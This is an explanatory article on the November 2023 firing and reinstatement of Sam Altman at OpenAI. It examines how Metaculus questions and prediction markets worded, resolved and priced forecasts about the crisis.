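# Metaculus questions on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023

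## The firing, the return, and how a Metaculus question works

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Over the next four and a half days the directors appointed two other people to the job, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and late on Tuesday 21 November the company announced that Altman was coming back. Throughout, people forecast events for fun or for money. Some gave probabilities on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts and scores them afterwards. Others traded on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Judging how well either group did requires knowing what was public at a given hour, and several developments came in the middle of the night.

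### Who could fire Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured so it could raise capital, but it left the nonprofit in control. In its notice of the firing, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The nonprofit's directors could therefore hire and fire the chief executive, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (blogging as thezvi) pointed out in *OpenAI*, a summary of the weekend's events. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

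Six people sat on OpenAI's board that Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The four members other than Altman and Brockman formed a majority. They said they fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They said almost nothing in public after that, so forecasters had to guess how the four would act under pressure.

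### From the firing to the reinstatement

According to an account Brockman posted on X, Altman joined a video call at noon that Friday with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was fired. Brockman got a call shortly after 12:23 and learned that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. These times appear to be Pacific, since CNN (2023) reports that Altman's call took place at about 3 p.m. Eastern. OpenAI announced the change around 12:30, naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive with immediate effect. Murati had known about the firing since the night before, and Microsoft learned of it about a minute before the announcement. Brockman quit within hours of the announcement.

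By Saturday afternoon, news outlets were reporting efforts to bring Altman back. The Information reported an investor campaign to reinstate him at 3:47 p.m. Pacific, according to the time stamps in *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, a list of the technology site's headlines. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a report by The Verge that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and let a 5 p.m. Pacific deadline pass. That night OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company was "optimistic" about getting Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday Altman was in the building on a guest badge, negotiating. CNN gives a 5 p.m. Pacific deadline for that day too, which is consistent with thezvi's count of two deadlines, one on each day. The board missed both.

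The news was hard to interpret on Sunday night. At 11:16 p.m. Eastern, Bloomberg reported that Murati, the interim chief executive, was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. Minutes later, The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff that Altman would not return and that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, would take over as interim chief executive. *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) included both reports by 11:55. Both were right, because Murati and the board that had appointed her disagreed about whether Altman should return. Most of the weekend's news came from unnamed sources, some of them presumably close to the talks. The Verge's Saturday report roughly matched the eventual outcome, three days before it happened.

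Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team. He posted the announcement at 2:53 a.m. on Monday in New York, when it was still Sunday in San Francisco, and Microsoft (2023) dates it 19 November. So does Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), which lists Shear's appointment under 20 November. The board had already replaced Murati with Shear, although these dates suggest that Microsoft hired Altman first.

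On Monday morning Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he signed the staff letter that came out the same morning. The signatories said they would leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, unless every current director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their positions back. They named Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd as examples of suitable directors.

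The number of signatures started at 505 and rose all day. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported more than 650 at 11:45 a.m., without giving a time zone. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported more than 700 by 2:33 p.m. Eastern, and WIRED counted 738 by 5:10 p.m. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the day's last figure, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%.

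On Monday night the letter did not yet look decisive, as it does in hindsight. The same Irish Times report described the three remaining holdouts as "resolute" and ready to find out whether the staff would really leave. Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest backer and Altman's new employer, told interviewers that day that he could not say who would be running OpenAI on Tuesday morning. An OpenAI vice-president wrote to staff that the two sides would talk again after some sleep.

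The deal for Altman's return came on Tuesday night, about 105 hours after his firing. Axios reported the time as just after 10 p.m. without giving a time zone. It must be Pacific time, because *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023), published at 1:51 a.m. Eastern, places OpenAI's post early on Wednesday morning.

| Event | Pacific | Eastern | UTC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever tells Altman he is out | Fri 17, 12:00 p.m. | Fri 17, 3:00 p.m. | Fri 17, 20:00 | Axios |
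| First deadline for the board | Sat 18, 5:00 p.m. | Sat 18, 8:00 p.m. | Sun 19, 01:00 | Oreskovic |
| Second deadline for the board | Sun 19, 5:00 p.m. | Sun 19, 8:00 p.m. | Mon 20, 01:00 | CNN |
| News of Shear's appointment | Sun 19, by 8:55 p.m. | Sun 19, by 11:55 p.m. | Mon 20, by 04:55 | Robison |
| Nadella announces the Microsoft jobs | Sun 19, 11:53 p.m. | Mon 20, 2:53 a.m. | Mon 20, 07:53 | thezvi |
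| Sutskever posts his regret | Mon 20, 5:15 a.m. | Mon 20, 8:15 a.m. | Mon 20, 13:15 | thezvi |
| News of the staff letter | Mon 20, by 6:49 a.m. | Mon 20, by 9:49 a.m. | Mon 20, by 14:49 | The Information |
| Return deal | Tue 21, just after 10 p.m. | Wed 22, just after 1 a.m. | Wed 22, just after 06:00 | Axios |

### What the return deal contained

OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle", with details still being worked out, for Altman to return as chief executive under an initial board of Taylor as chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, that Brockman would return to the company, and that there would be an independent investigation of the events. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat back.

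Altman's team had at first called for every director to resign, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. By holding out, the board kept D'Angelo, got the departing directors a say in who replaced them, and secured the investigation. The three initial members could then appoint up to six more. The staff got Altman, Brockman and Taylor, but not the resignation of every director, which their letter had demanded.

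The formal reinstatement took another week. On 29 November OpenAI published a message from Altman telling staff that he was returning as chief executive and that Murati would again be chief technology officer. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) had reported the news by 8:15 p.m. Eastern.

So there are two defensible dates for Altman's return, or three if 21 November in California and 22 November in New York count separately. It is also unclear whether the board "survived", because one of the four directors who fired Altman kept his seat. On a forecasting site, somebody has to rule on both points.

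### How a Metaculus question works

A Metaculus question starts as a proposal. Staff write many of them, but anyone with an account can submit one, and moderators select the best and edit the wording. Metaculus tries to approve only as many as its forecasters can properly consider, though authors can flag urgent ones. The crisis lasted less than five days, and forecasting on a question could not begin until its review was finished.

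The most important part of a Metaculus question is its resolution criteria, which state in advance what will count as a Yes or a No. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. A question usually also has a background section for context, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict. An author who wrote "Will OpenAI announce that..." would have settled the choice between 22 and 29 November in advance, while the wording "Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI?" alone would have left it to whoever resolved the question.

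Each question also has an opening date, a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and an expected resolution date. If the answer becomes clear early, Metaculus can move the closing time back to a point when the outcome was still uncertain. A deadline with no time zone means UTC. In UTC, 21 November ended at 4 p.m. San Francisco time, six hours before OpenAI announced the deal. A question with a deadline of "before 22 November" and no stated time zone would therefore have resolved No, even though it was still the 21st in California when the deal was announced.

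While a question is open, forecasters enter a probability and can change or withdraw it. Metaculus combines the standing forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The site illustrates this with a five-day example that has three forecasters and, for simplicity, weights all forecasts equally. On the first day Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, and the median drops to 60%. After the third day Bailey withdraws, and it falls to 50%. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the second day's median would still have been 60%. Using a median limits the effect of one wild guess, but it also limits the effect of one forecaster who actually knows something.

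Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. It also often puts related outcomes, such as several candidates for one job, on a single page as a question group. Each candidate then gets a separate yes-or-no forecast with its own median, and the medians don't have to add up to 100%, even if only one candidate can win.

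Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They can resolve it as Yes or No, or as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened. They can also annul it if the facts are clear but the question no longer fits them, usually because one of its assumptions turned out to be false. For example, a question about what Shear would do in his first hundred days as chief executive would be annulled because he left the job within days. Annulment was still fairly new, as Metaculus had introduced it in April 2023. Forecasters receive no scores for ambiguous or annulled questions.

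### Forecasts and prices

Prediction markets produce probabilities through trading. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if Altman returns sells for 40 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to make 20 cents on each contract, so they buy. Buying pushes the price up, and at 60 cents that trader no longer has a reason to buy. Observers can then read the price as a rough probability, assuming enough people with enough at stake have had the chance to trade against it.

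Manifold users bet with play money called mana. Any user can open a market within minutes, and its creator normally decides how it resolves. Metaculus does not allow this, and its guide to question writing tells authors to leave resolution to its administrators. Manifold's system is quicker, which matters a lot during a weekend like this one, but traders have to rely on a stranger to be careful and honest. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Polymarket traders pay in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, while Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange that takes dollars. A bad forecast loses money on either site, whereas on Metaculus it loses points and sometimes a share of a tournament's prize money.

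Inside knowledge also affects the two designs differently. An OpenAI employee who heard about Shear on Sunday evening, before the press did, could have moved a market price alone within seconds by betting enough. On Metaculus, the same employee would have changed one forecast among many. But market prices are also noisier, because a rich trader with a bad theory can move them just as easily, especially when few others are trading. The community prediction is steadier, but it reflects news only as forecasters return to the site and update their numbers. Many American forecasters were presumably asleep when Nadella posted at three in the morning Eastern time.

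## What Metaculus asked and how the questions resolved

Metaculus opened its first questions about the crisis on Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. Most were about Altman: whether he would return, start or join a rival company, or be indicted. On Monday, when the staff letter came out, the site added questions about the board and about how many employees OpenAI would lose. On Tuesday it added one about the research team that Altman and Brockman were going to lead at Microsoft, but that question became moot about a day later. The table lists the questions by Metaculus question number, along with a follow-up from February 2024. A dash marks a figure missing from Metaculus' archived pages.

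| No. | Question | Opened | Closed | Forecasters | Last community prediction | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19998 | Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026? | Probably 18 Nov 2023 | – | 179 | 99% | Yes |
| 19999 | Will Sam Altman be indicted before 2026? | 18 Nov 2023 | 31 Dec 2025 | 62 | 0.1% (Nov 2025) | Due 1 Jan 2026 |
| 20005 | Will Altman and Brockman start a new AI company, or join a competitor, before 2025? | 18 Nov 2023 | 31 Dec 2024 | 133 | 0.1% | No |
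| 20031 | If Altman is the next non-interim CEO, will OpenAI solve alignment by 30 June 2027? | 18 Nov 2023 | 31 Mar 2024 | – | – | Due 15 July 2027 |
| 20043 | Will the majority of the board leave before 1 December 2023? | 20 Nov 2023 | 30 Nov 2023 | 59 | 93% | Yes |
| 20044 | Will OpenAI have fewer than 600, 300 or 100 employees before 2024? | 20 Nov 2023 | 31 Dec 2023 | 32 | – | No to all three |
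| 20053 | When will Altman and Brockman's research team release a model or feature? | 21 Nov 2023 | 29 Nov 2023 | – | – | Annulled |
| 20468 | Will Sam Altman leave OpenAI (again) before 2025? | 3 Feb 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | 48 | 0.1% | No |

### What counted as a return

Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman return to OpenAI as CEO before 2026?* drew more forecasters than any of the other questions. The final median was 99% and the mean was 97%. If every forecast counted equally, having six of the 179 forecasters still at 40% would be enough to explain the gap. They may have entered a number during the weekend and never returned to the site.

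The archived page gives neither the resolution criteria nor the dates. The question is numbered directly before the indictment question, which opened on 18 November, so this one probably opened the same day. Its end date is harder to determine. Many forecasters must have updated after the return deal, because people betting real money were much less sure beforehand. CoinDesk's *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023) reports that one Polymarket trader had paid an average of 65 cents for contracts on Altman's return, and another had paid 46.

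The community prediction's baseline score of 0.6 gives a rough idea of how long the question stayed open. Metaculus averages a forecast's points over the planned life of a question and counts the days after an early resolution as zero. The planned life was about 774 days, assuming a close at the end of 2025, so a correct forecast of 99% would have earned 0.6 in a little under five days. The deal came only about four days after the question opened, and the forecast was presumably well below 99% for most of that time. The question therefore probably stayed open for at least a couple of days after the deal. That fits a resolution on 29 November, when OpenAI formally reinstated Altman, but it also fits an administrator not resolving the question until after the Thanksgiving holiday.

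The answer was the same whether "return" meant the deal or the formal reinstatement, since both came more than two years before the deadline, but the choice affected when Metaculus could resolve the question. Press coverage didn't settle the date, because it used the same word for both events. Fortune (2023) wrote on 22 November that OpenAI had "reinstated" Altman, and a week later Fortune (2023) reported that he was "officially reinstated". In the week between, OpenAI had an agreement in principle that could still have failed.

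The rules of two prediction markets show how an author could have settled in advance whether an announcement was enough. Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) paid out on whoever OpenAI announced as its next permanent chief executive, and its rules stated that an announcement was sufficient. Kalshi closed the Altman contract at 10:13 a.m. Eastern on 22 November, about nine hours after the deal. Polymarket's contract was stricter. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's rules and trades, it depended on whether Altman "resumes his role as CEO" by the end of 2023, so an agreement to return was not enough.

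Polymarket relies on an outside system called UMA to resolve its contracts. Someone proposes an answer, and if others dispute it, holders of UMA's token vote. Hours after the deal, CoinDesk reported that the contract was still unresolved because nobody had proposed an answer. The same article describes an earlier dispute over whether searchers had "found" the submersible Titan. The token holders voted for Yes, which led to more argument about the voting. Polymarket wasn't consistent about announcements either. For a contract on whether Altman would rejoin the board by 30 November, Struct gives a rule under which an announcement was enough, whatever date it took effect.

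Kalshi's wording lets the market resolve quickly, but it could pay out on a deal that later collapses. Polymarket's wording for the chief executive contract avoids that risk but allows a week of argument about what Altman's job was on 23 November.

### A deadline two years away

The "before 2026" deadline gave Altman more than 25 months to come back, so the central forecast during the crisis had to combine the chance of a return within days with the chance that the talks would fail and he would return later. For example, a forecaster who gave a 35% chance to a return that week, and a 15% chance to a later return if the talks failed, should have forecast 35% plus 15% of the remaining 65%, or about 45%. Anyone who read that as the chance that the negotiations would succeed would have overestimated it by ten points.

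A later return was plausible. Shear was only the interim CEO, and nearly all the staff wanted Altman back. If Altman had gone to Microsoft, a new board could still have hired him in 2024 or 2025. The Metaculus forecast is therefore best read as an upper limit on the chance of a return that week. Polymarket's contract allowed about six weeks, so people with the same beliefs should have priced it at or below the Metaculus forecast.

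The long deadline also made delay less informative. On a contract with a week to run, each deadline the board missed used up a good part of the remaining time, so the price should have fallen for that reason alone. On Metaculus, a day was just over 0.1% of the time allowed. Forecasters there had good reason to respond to news about who was winning, but little reason to change their forecasts just because another evening had passed without a deal.

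Read literally, the title was also about an event, so a return of a single day would have counted. Manifold's *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI* instead depended on who held the job at the end of 2024, even if Altman left and returned before then. If the new board had fired him again in January 2024 for good, the Metaculus question would still have resolved Yes, while Manifold's market would have resolved No. People who expected his return to be short-lived could reasonably have given quite different probabilities on the two sites.

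The distant deadline was a good choice in one respect, because no dispute over time zones or paperwork could change the answer. But forecasters who wanted to make a precise prediction about that week had to do it elsewhere.

### Did Microsoft count as a competitor?

The question about a rival company had "competitor" in its title, but its resolution did not depend on that word. Manifold's *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company*, a play-money copy that resolves the same way as the original, includes the main criteria. Before 1 January 2025, both men had to be co-founders of a new company that aimed to train foundation models (large general-purpose models, like the one behind ChatGPT), or employees of an existing company that did. They had to be at the same company, and it couldn't be OpenAI.

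Microsoft seems to have counted as a competitor under those criteria, even though it was OpenAI's largest backer, because it trained language models of its own. The resolution depended on whether Altman and Brockman ever became Microsoft employees. Nadella announced on 20 November, Eastern time, that they would be joining, but two days later both were on their way back to OpenAI. If an administrator had treated the announcement as employment, the question would have resolved Yes within about two days of opening.

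Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023) resolved No on 6 January 2025, probably because a job that was announced but never started did not count as employment. Metaculus' fine print, which Manifold's copy omits, may have addressed this point.

Metaculus opened this question more than a day before Nadella's post, so its author could hardly have planned for it. Kalshi wrote *Sam Altman starts new company before 2024?* (2023) later, and explicitly excluded "his Microsoft role" along with any job running an existing AI company. Kalshi would have counted a new venture in AI chips, but Metaculus would have counted one only if it also aimed to train models. Kalshi's page still contained a mistake, because its rules required a new organisation before 2024 while its introductory text referred to the end of 2024.

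RyanBeck (2023) took the Microsoft move for granted in *When will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's "advanced AI research team" release*, which asked when the team would release a model or a new feature for an existing one. The question opened on 21 November and was due to run until 30 June 2026, but the return deal meant that there would be no such team.

Metaculus annulled the question on 29 November, the day Altman was formally reinstated. The timing is consistent with the administrators waiting until his return was official, but it may be a coincidence. Annulling the question seems right, because forecasters had estimated how long Microsoft's team would take, assuming there was one. If Metaculus had instead ruled that no release had come by June 2026, those who expected the team to be slow would have scored well because it never existed.

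### A majority of which board?

When Metaculus' question *Will the majority of OpenAI's Board of Directors leave the Board* (2023) opened on 20 November, the board had shrunk from six members to four. All four except D'Angelo then left under the deal for Altman's return.

Whether that was a majority depends on the starting point. Three of the four directors in office on 20 November left, which is a majority. Five of the six directors from before the firing had gone if Altman and Brockman are included, which is also a majority. But if only departures after the question opened counted, three of those six had left, which is exactly half, and the answer should have been No. Counting from the four is the most natural reading, because those were the people the staff who signed the letter wanted out. The archived page doesn't include the criteria, and the Yes is compatible with either of the first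 two counts.

The word "leave" could also have made the question hard to resolve. OpenAI made the new board official only a day or so before the deadline. If the lawyers had needed a few more days, someone would have had to decide whether a director who had agreed to go counted as having left. That might be why the final forecast was 93%, with a range of 89% to 99%, even though the departures had been public for over a week. The title did make clear that leaving the board was enough, which mattered because Sutskever lost his seat but remained at the company until May 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

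Kalshi's *OpenAI board members leaving before 2024?* (2023) avoided counting departures by having a separate contract for each director, and it accepted an announcement as proof. The contracts on Toner, McCauley and Sutskever resolved Yes, and the one on D'Angelo resolved No. Polymarket's contract, as Struct reproduces it, was much harder to satisfy because it required all four of them to resign or be replaced by 26 November. D'Angelo stayed, which was enough for a No. Even if he had agreed to go, the formal change came three days after the deadline, and traders would have had to argue about what "officially stepping down" meant. A trader who correctly expected most of the board to leave and bet Yes on Polymarket would therefore have lost.

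*Will OpenAI have fewer than the following numbers of employees* (RyanBeck, 2023) set thresholds of 600, 300 and 100 for the period before 1 January 2024. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so around 170 of them (22%) would have had to leave for the headcount to fall below the highest threshold. If all 747 people who signed the letter threatening to leave had left, about 23 would have remained, and all three answers would have been Yes. Metaculus resolved all three No on 4 January.

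That result doesn't show whether the threat was a bluff, because the board gave way before anyone had to act on it. The wording is slightly inconsistent, since the title uses "fewer than" while the options use "≤", which would have made a headcount of exactly 600 ambiguous. The staff stayed, so this didn't affect the resolution.

### The questions with longer horizons

Metaculus also asked who would be OpenAI's next "non-interim" chief executive, with Altman as one of the options. Without that qualifier, the question would have had an answer before it opened, because Murati, and Shear after her, were only interim chief executives. "Next" was a slightly odd word to apply to Altman, who had held the job until that Friday, but Kalshi used it too and paid out on Altman.

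Metaculus also created a conditional question, in which forecasters estimate the probability of one event given another. Metaculus' *Next OpenAI CEO (Sam Altman)* (2023) paired Altman's return with a question about whether OpenAI would announce, by 30 June 2027, that it had solved the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. Forecasters gave one probability if Altman was the next permanent chief executive and another if he wasn't. Metaculus annuls the half whose condition turns out to be false.

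Comparing the two numbers would have shown whether forecasters expected more progress with Altman in charge or without him. It would not have shown that Altman himself made the difference, because much of the staff might also have left if he had stayed away. The only surviving number is the 11% community prediction that Metaculus' *Next OpenAI CEO (Sam Altman)* displayed in December 2024, with no indication of which half it belonged to. Forecasting had closed on 31 March that year, before the two leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May.

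The indictment question arose in the first hours of speculation about why the board had complained that Altman was not candid. A leaked memo then stated that the firing "was not made in response to malfeasance", as CoinDesk noted. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman be indicted before 2026?* (2023) was 1% at one point, with 54 forecasters, and had fallen to 0.1% by November 2025, with 62. The title doesn't limit the charge to OpenAI matters, so forecasters had to consider any charge that might be brought over two years.

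In February 2024 Metaculus opened *Will Sam Altman leave OpenAI (again) before 2025?* (2024), which resolved No with a final forecast of 0.1%. The "(again)" counts the November firing as a departure, although Altman was out for less than five days if counted to the deal, or twelve if counted to his formal reinstatement. The title also dropped the words "as CEO", which leaves unclear how the question would have resolved if he had stepped down as CEO but stayed at the company in another role.

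## How the odds moved between 17 and 22 November

The archived Metaculus page on Altman's return gives only the final forecast, which isn't enough to reconstruct how the community prediction moved during the crisis. Market prices can't substitute for that history, because different people were trading contracts with different deadlines. The record of those prices is also patchy, consisting mostly of what journalists, bloggers or users quoted at the time, sometimes half a day apart.

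| Eastern time | Site | Price of Altman as chief executive | Latest big news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend of 18–19 Nov | Manifold | About 50% | Talks about his return |
| Mon 20, by 2:44 a.m. | Polymarket | 10% | Shear's appointment |
| Mon 20, by midday | Polymarket | Low of 18% | Microsoft's offer, then the staff letter |
| Mon 20, afternoon | Polymarket | 48–53% | More than 700 signatures |
| Mon 20, evening, to Tue 21, morning | Kalshi | Near 60% | Talks continuing |
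| Tue 21, by 2:33 a.m. | Polymarket | 55% | Bloomberg's report on the talks |
| Tue 21, afternoon | Kalshi | High of 88% | Talks continuing |
| Tue 21, last price before the deal | Kalshi | 76% | Talks continuing |
| Wed 22, by 3:26 a.m. | Polymarket | About 98% | Return deal |

### The weekend on Manifold

On Saturday, the day after the firing, Manifold's traders did not expect Altman to return. They thought Murati was most likely to become the next permanent chief executive and that Altman would most likely start another company. After the press reported that he might come back, a market on his return stood at about 50%, and another on whether he would start a new AI company stood at 38%.

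In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Scott Alexander described four stages in the graph of one Manifold market: the sudden firing, a first plan to bring Altman back, the failure of that plan, and a second plan that worked. The market had opened in September, before the firing, so it must have asked whether Altman would be chief executive, not whether he would return. It may have been the Manifold market on whether he would hold the job at the end of 2024, because that market's page labels the same turning points.

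The copy of the graph in Alexander's post wrongly showed the probability falling gradually from October to late November, as if traders had seen the firing coming. Alexander pointed out that on Manifold's own site the probability held steady until the day of the firing and then collapsed.

People also shared a much wilder graph as a joke about how crazy the crisis was. It came from a market on why the board had fired Altman, in which traders bet about 1.7 million mana. Alexander blamed the market's design, which let users add their own answers. They added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", so the price of any single answer meant little. A yes-or-no market on Altman's return didn't have that problem, so its swings are better evidence of what traders believed.

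### What pushed the price down to 10%

By early Monday, Polymarket's price for a return by the end of 2023 was 10%, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). The price may have been that low because the board had appointed Shear late on Sunday and Nadella had announced at 2:53 a.m. Eastern that Altman was joining Microsoft.

CoinDesk's article of 20 November appears to have come out nine minutes before Nadella's post. It is stamped 7:44 a.m., with no time zone. CoinDesk's later article about the return deal has a similar stamp, 6:17 a.m. on 22 November, and lists updates at 6:33 and 8:26 UTC. If 6:17 were Eastern time, CoinDesk would have updated the article hours before publishing it, so the stamp must be in UTC. If the earlier stamp is also in UTC, that article came out at 2:44 a.m. Eastern and Nadella posted at 2:53. Michigan Public's *Ousted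 OpenAI leader Sam Altman joins Microsoft* (2023) also places the post "just before 3 a.m. ET".

Nine minutes is a thin margin, but the text of the article supports the same conclusion. CoinDesk attributes the fall to a report of Shear's appointment and doesn't mention Microsoft, even though it covers bets on what Altman would do next, including one that gave a 24% chance that he would announce a new company by 24 November. The writer is unlikely to have left out the Microsoft job if they had known about it. The 10% price therefore came before the Microsoft news and was probably a response to Shear's appointment, though a few traders may have heard about Microsoft early.

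The article also says that the price "flipped" on Sunday, which suggests that traders had thought a return more likely than not until then. Prices on Manifold fell to a similar level. One user's purchase there, most likely made after Shear's appointment, moved the price for the end of 2024 from 11% to 12%. Reporters had reached the same conclusion. *Turmoil at OpenAI*, The Verge's running coverage by Porter, Heath and Patel, included the headline "Sam Altman isn't coming back to OpenAI".

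### Why Microsoft's offer could push the odds either way

The simplest reading of Nadella's post was that Altman had found another job and no longer needed his old one, which should have lowered the odds of his return.

But the offer also gave Altman's supporters more leverage. Quitting OpenAI in protest would normally have meant giving up a job at a company working on a deal that valued it at nearly $90 billion. Now employees could follow Altman to Microsoft, and the staff letter relied on that offer, as CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* reported. Microsoft's chief technology officer later promised to match their pay. The board might have refused the demands of employees with nowhere else to go, but Microsoft's offer was open to all of them, so the board risked losing almost all of the company's staff.

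The hiring was also less final than it looked. The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) cited sources who called it a "holding pattern", because Microsoft had needed some resolution before the stock market opened on Monday. Altman wasn't yet in Microsoft's staff directory. A trader who knew this on Monday morning would have had little reason to lower the odds of a return.

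Isolating the effect of the offer would require odds from between 2:53 a.m., when Nadella posted, and 8:15 a.m., when Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing, but none of the press reports quotes any. Later odds could also reflect Sutskever's statement and the staff letter, which Windows Central's *Microsoft hires OpenAI's Sam Altman after being fired as CEO last week* (2023) was reporting by 9:36 a.m.

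CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reports that during the American business day, Polymarket's price went as low as 18% by midday, rose to 50%, and then stayed between 48% and 53% for the afternoon. Even the low was above the overnight price of 10%, so by then the offer, Sutskever's change of mind and the letter had, if anything, raised traders' estimates of Altman's chances. How much each of them contributed is unknown.

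The low is still surprising if it came close to noon, because the letter had been out for more than two hours, most of the staff had signed it, and traders still gave Altman less than one chance in five. CoinDesk's wording also allows for a low earlier in the morning, before most traders had taken in the letter, and the letter could then account for much of the rise to 50%. If the low came at noon, something else probably contributed to the rise.

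Several developments may explain the price move. The number of signatures passed 700 during the afternoon. The Verge reported that Altman and Brockman were still willing to come back if the directors who had fired them stepped aside. It also reported that three of the four directors still opposed Altman after Sutskever's switch, so only two more had to change their minds to give him a majority. The article came out before 6:18 p.m., when The Verge updated it with Nadella's comment that he was "open to both options", but traders may have moved the price before any of this appeared.

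Altman's return had come to seem so unlikely that The Verge's staff recorded a podcast on Monday about what might happen next without considering it. Porter and colleagues admitted this in their coverage the same day.

### From 10% to 55%

By 2:33 a.m. Eastern on Tuesday, Polymarket's price was 55%. CoinDesk reported that the favourite had changed twice in 24 hours. Counting these reversals is a poor way to measure how much traders changed their minds, because a move from 49% to 51% counts while a move from 10% to 45% doesn't.

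Odds are a better measure of the move from 10% to 55%. They are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds went from 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9, to 0.55 / 0.45, or 11 to 9, an 11-fold increase.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, someone should move from 10% to 55% only if the evidence is 11 times as likely when Altman is coming back as when he isn't. For example, a trader might have given a staff revolt on that scale a 66% chance if Altman was on his way back and a 6% chance if he wasn't.

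Most of the elevenfold rise in the odds came around the middle of the day. The odds roughly doubled as the probability went from 10% to 18%, then grew by a factor of about 4.6 as it rose to 50%, and by a factor of only 1.2 as it rose to 55%. CoinDesk linked the last step, which made Altman the favourite again, to a Bloomberg report that the two sides were negotiating intensively.

All of this assumes that 10% was a sensible price. If traders had overreacted to Shear's appointment, some of the rise was a correction rather than a response to news. The market was also small enough that one person could affect the odds. Traders had bet about $211,000 on the contract by early Tuesday and about $275,000 by the time of the deal. CoinDesk's figures for one winner, a Chinese cryptocurrency investor who posts as Xinako, imply a bet of about $30,000 on Yes, equal to more than a tenth of the $275,000.

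### Would Shear last the week?

Polymarket had a second contract that should have moved in the opposite direction. According to Struct's *Emmett Shear still CEO of OpenAI by end of week* (2023), Yes paid out if Shear remained in the "official position" of chief executive through Sunday 26 November. The price fell as low as 32% during Monday's trading hours. By early Tuesday it was back at 68%, when Altman's return was at 55%.

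Those two prices add up to 123%, but they are compatible because the return contract ran until 31 December and the Shear contract only until Sunday. If Shear had a 68% chance of lasting the week, Altman had at most a 32% chance of replacing him by then. At least 23 points of Altman's 55% therefore had to come from a return between 27 November and the end of the year. Together, the prices implied that a return was more likely than not but would probably take more than a week.

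That was a reasonable view on Monday night. According to Bloomberg, as Porter and colleagues noted, Shear was helping to mediate the talks about Altman's return, and an OpenAI executive had told staff not to expect a final answer that night. An interim chief executive who is negotiating his predecessor's return could easily stay until the deal is final. But the Shear price is weak evidence of what traders believed about timing, because they had bet only about $40,000 on it by the time of the deal, and a few careless bets could have produced the same price.

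The deal came less than 24 hours later, and the price of Yes on the Shear contract collapsed. The contract's wording still let a trader argue that Shear had officially lasted the week, because OpenAI didn't formally reinstate Altman until 29 November, three days after the contract ended. But among the last 25 trades that Struct lists, the highest price for Yes was 5 cents, and most were well under 1 cent.

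### Kalshi's traders and "the start"

On Monday afternoon, Kalshi opened a market on Altman's return. After the deal, an article on Kalshi's news site claimed that its traders had been bullish "from the start", apart from a few brief dips, and had considered his return "a foregone conclusion".

The first part is true only because Kalshi didn't open its market until 4:45 p.m. Eastern on 20 November, 14 hours after CoinDesk reported the 10% price. Kalshi therefore has no prices from Sunday night, when the news was worst. It also missed Monday's low of 18%, even if CoinDesk meant midday in California (3 p.m. Eastern). By the time Kalshi opened, the staff letter was out and Polymarket's price had probably recovered to about 50%.

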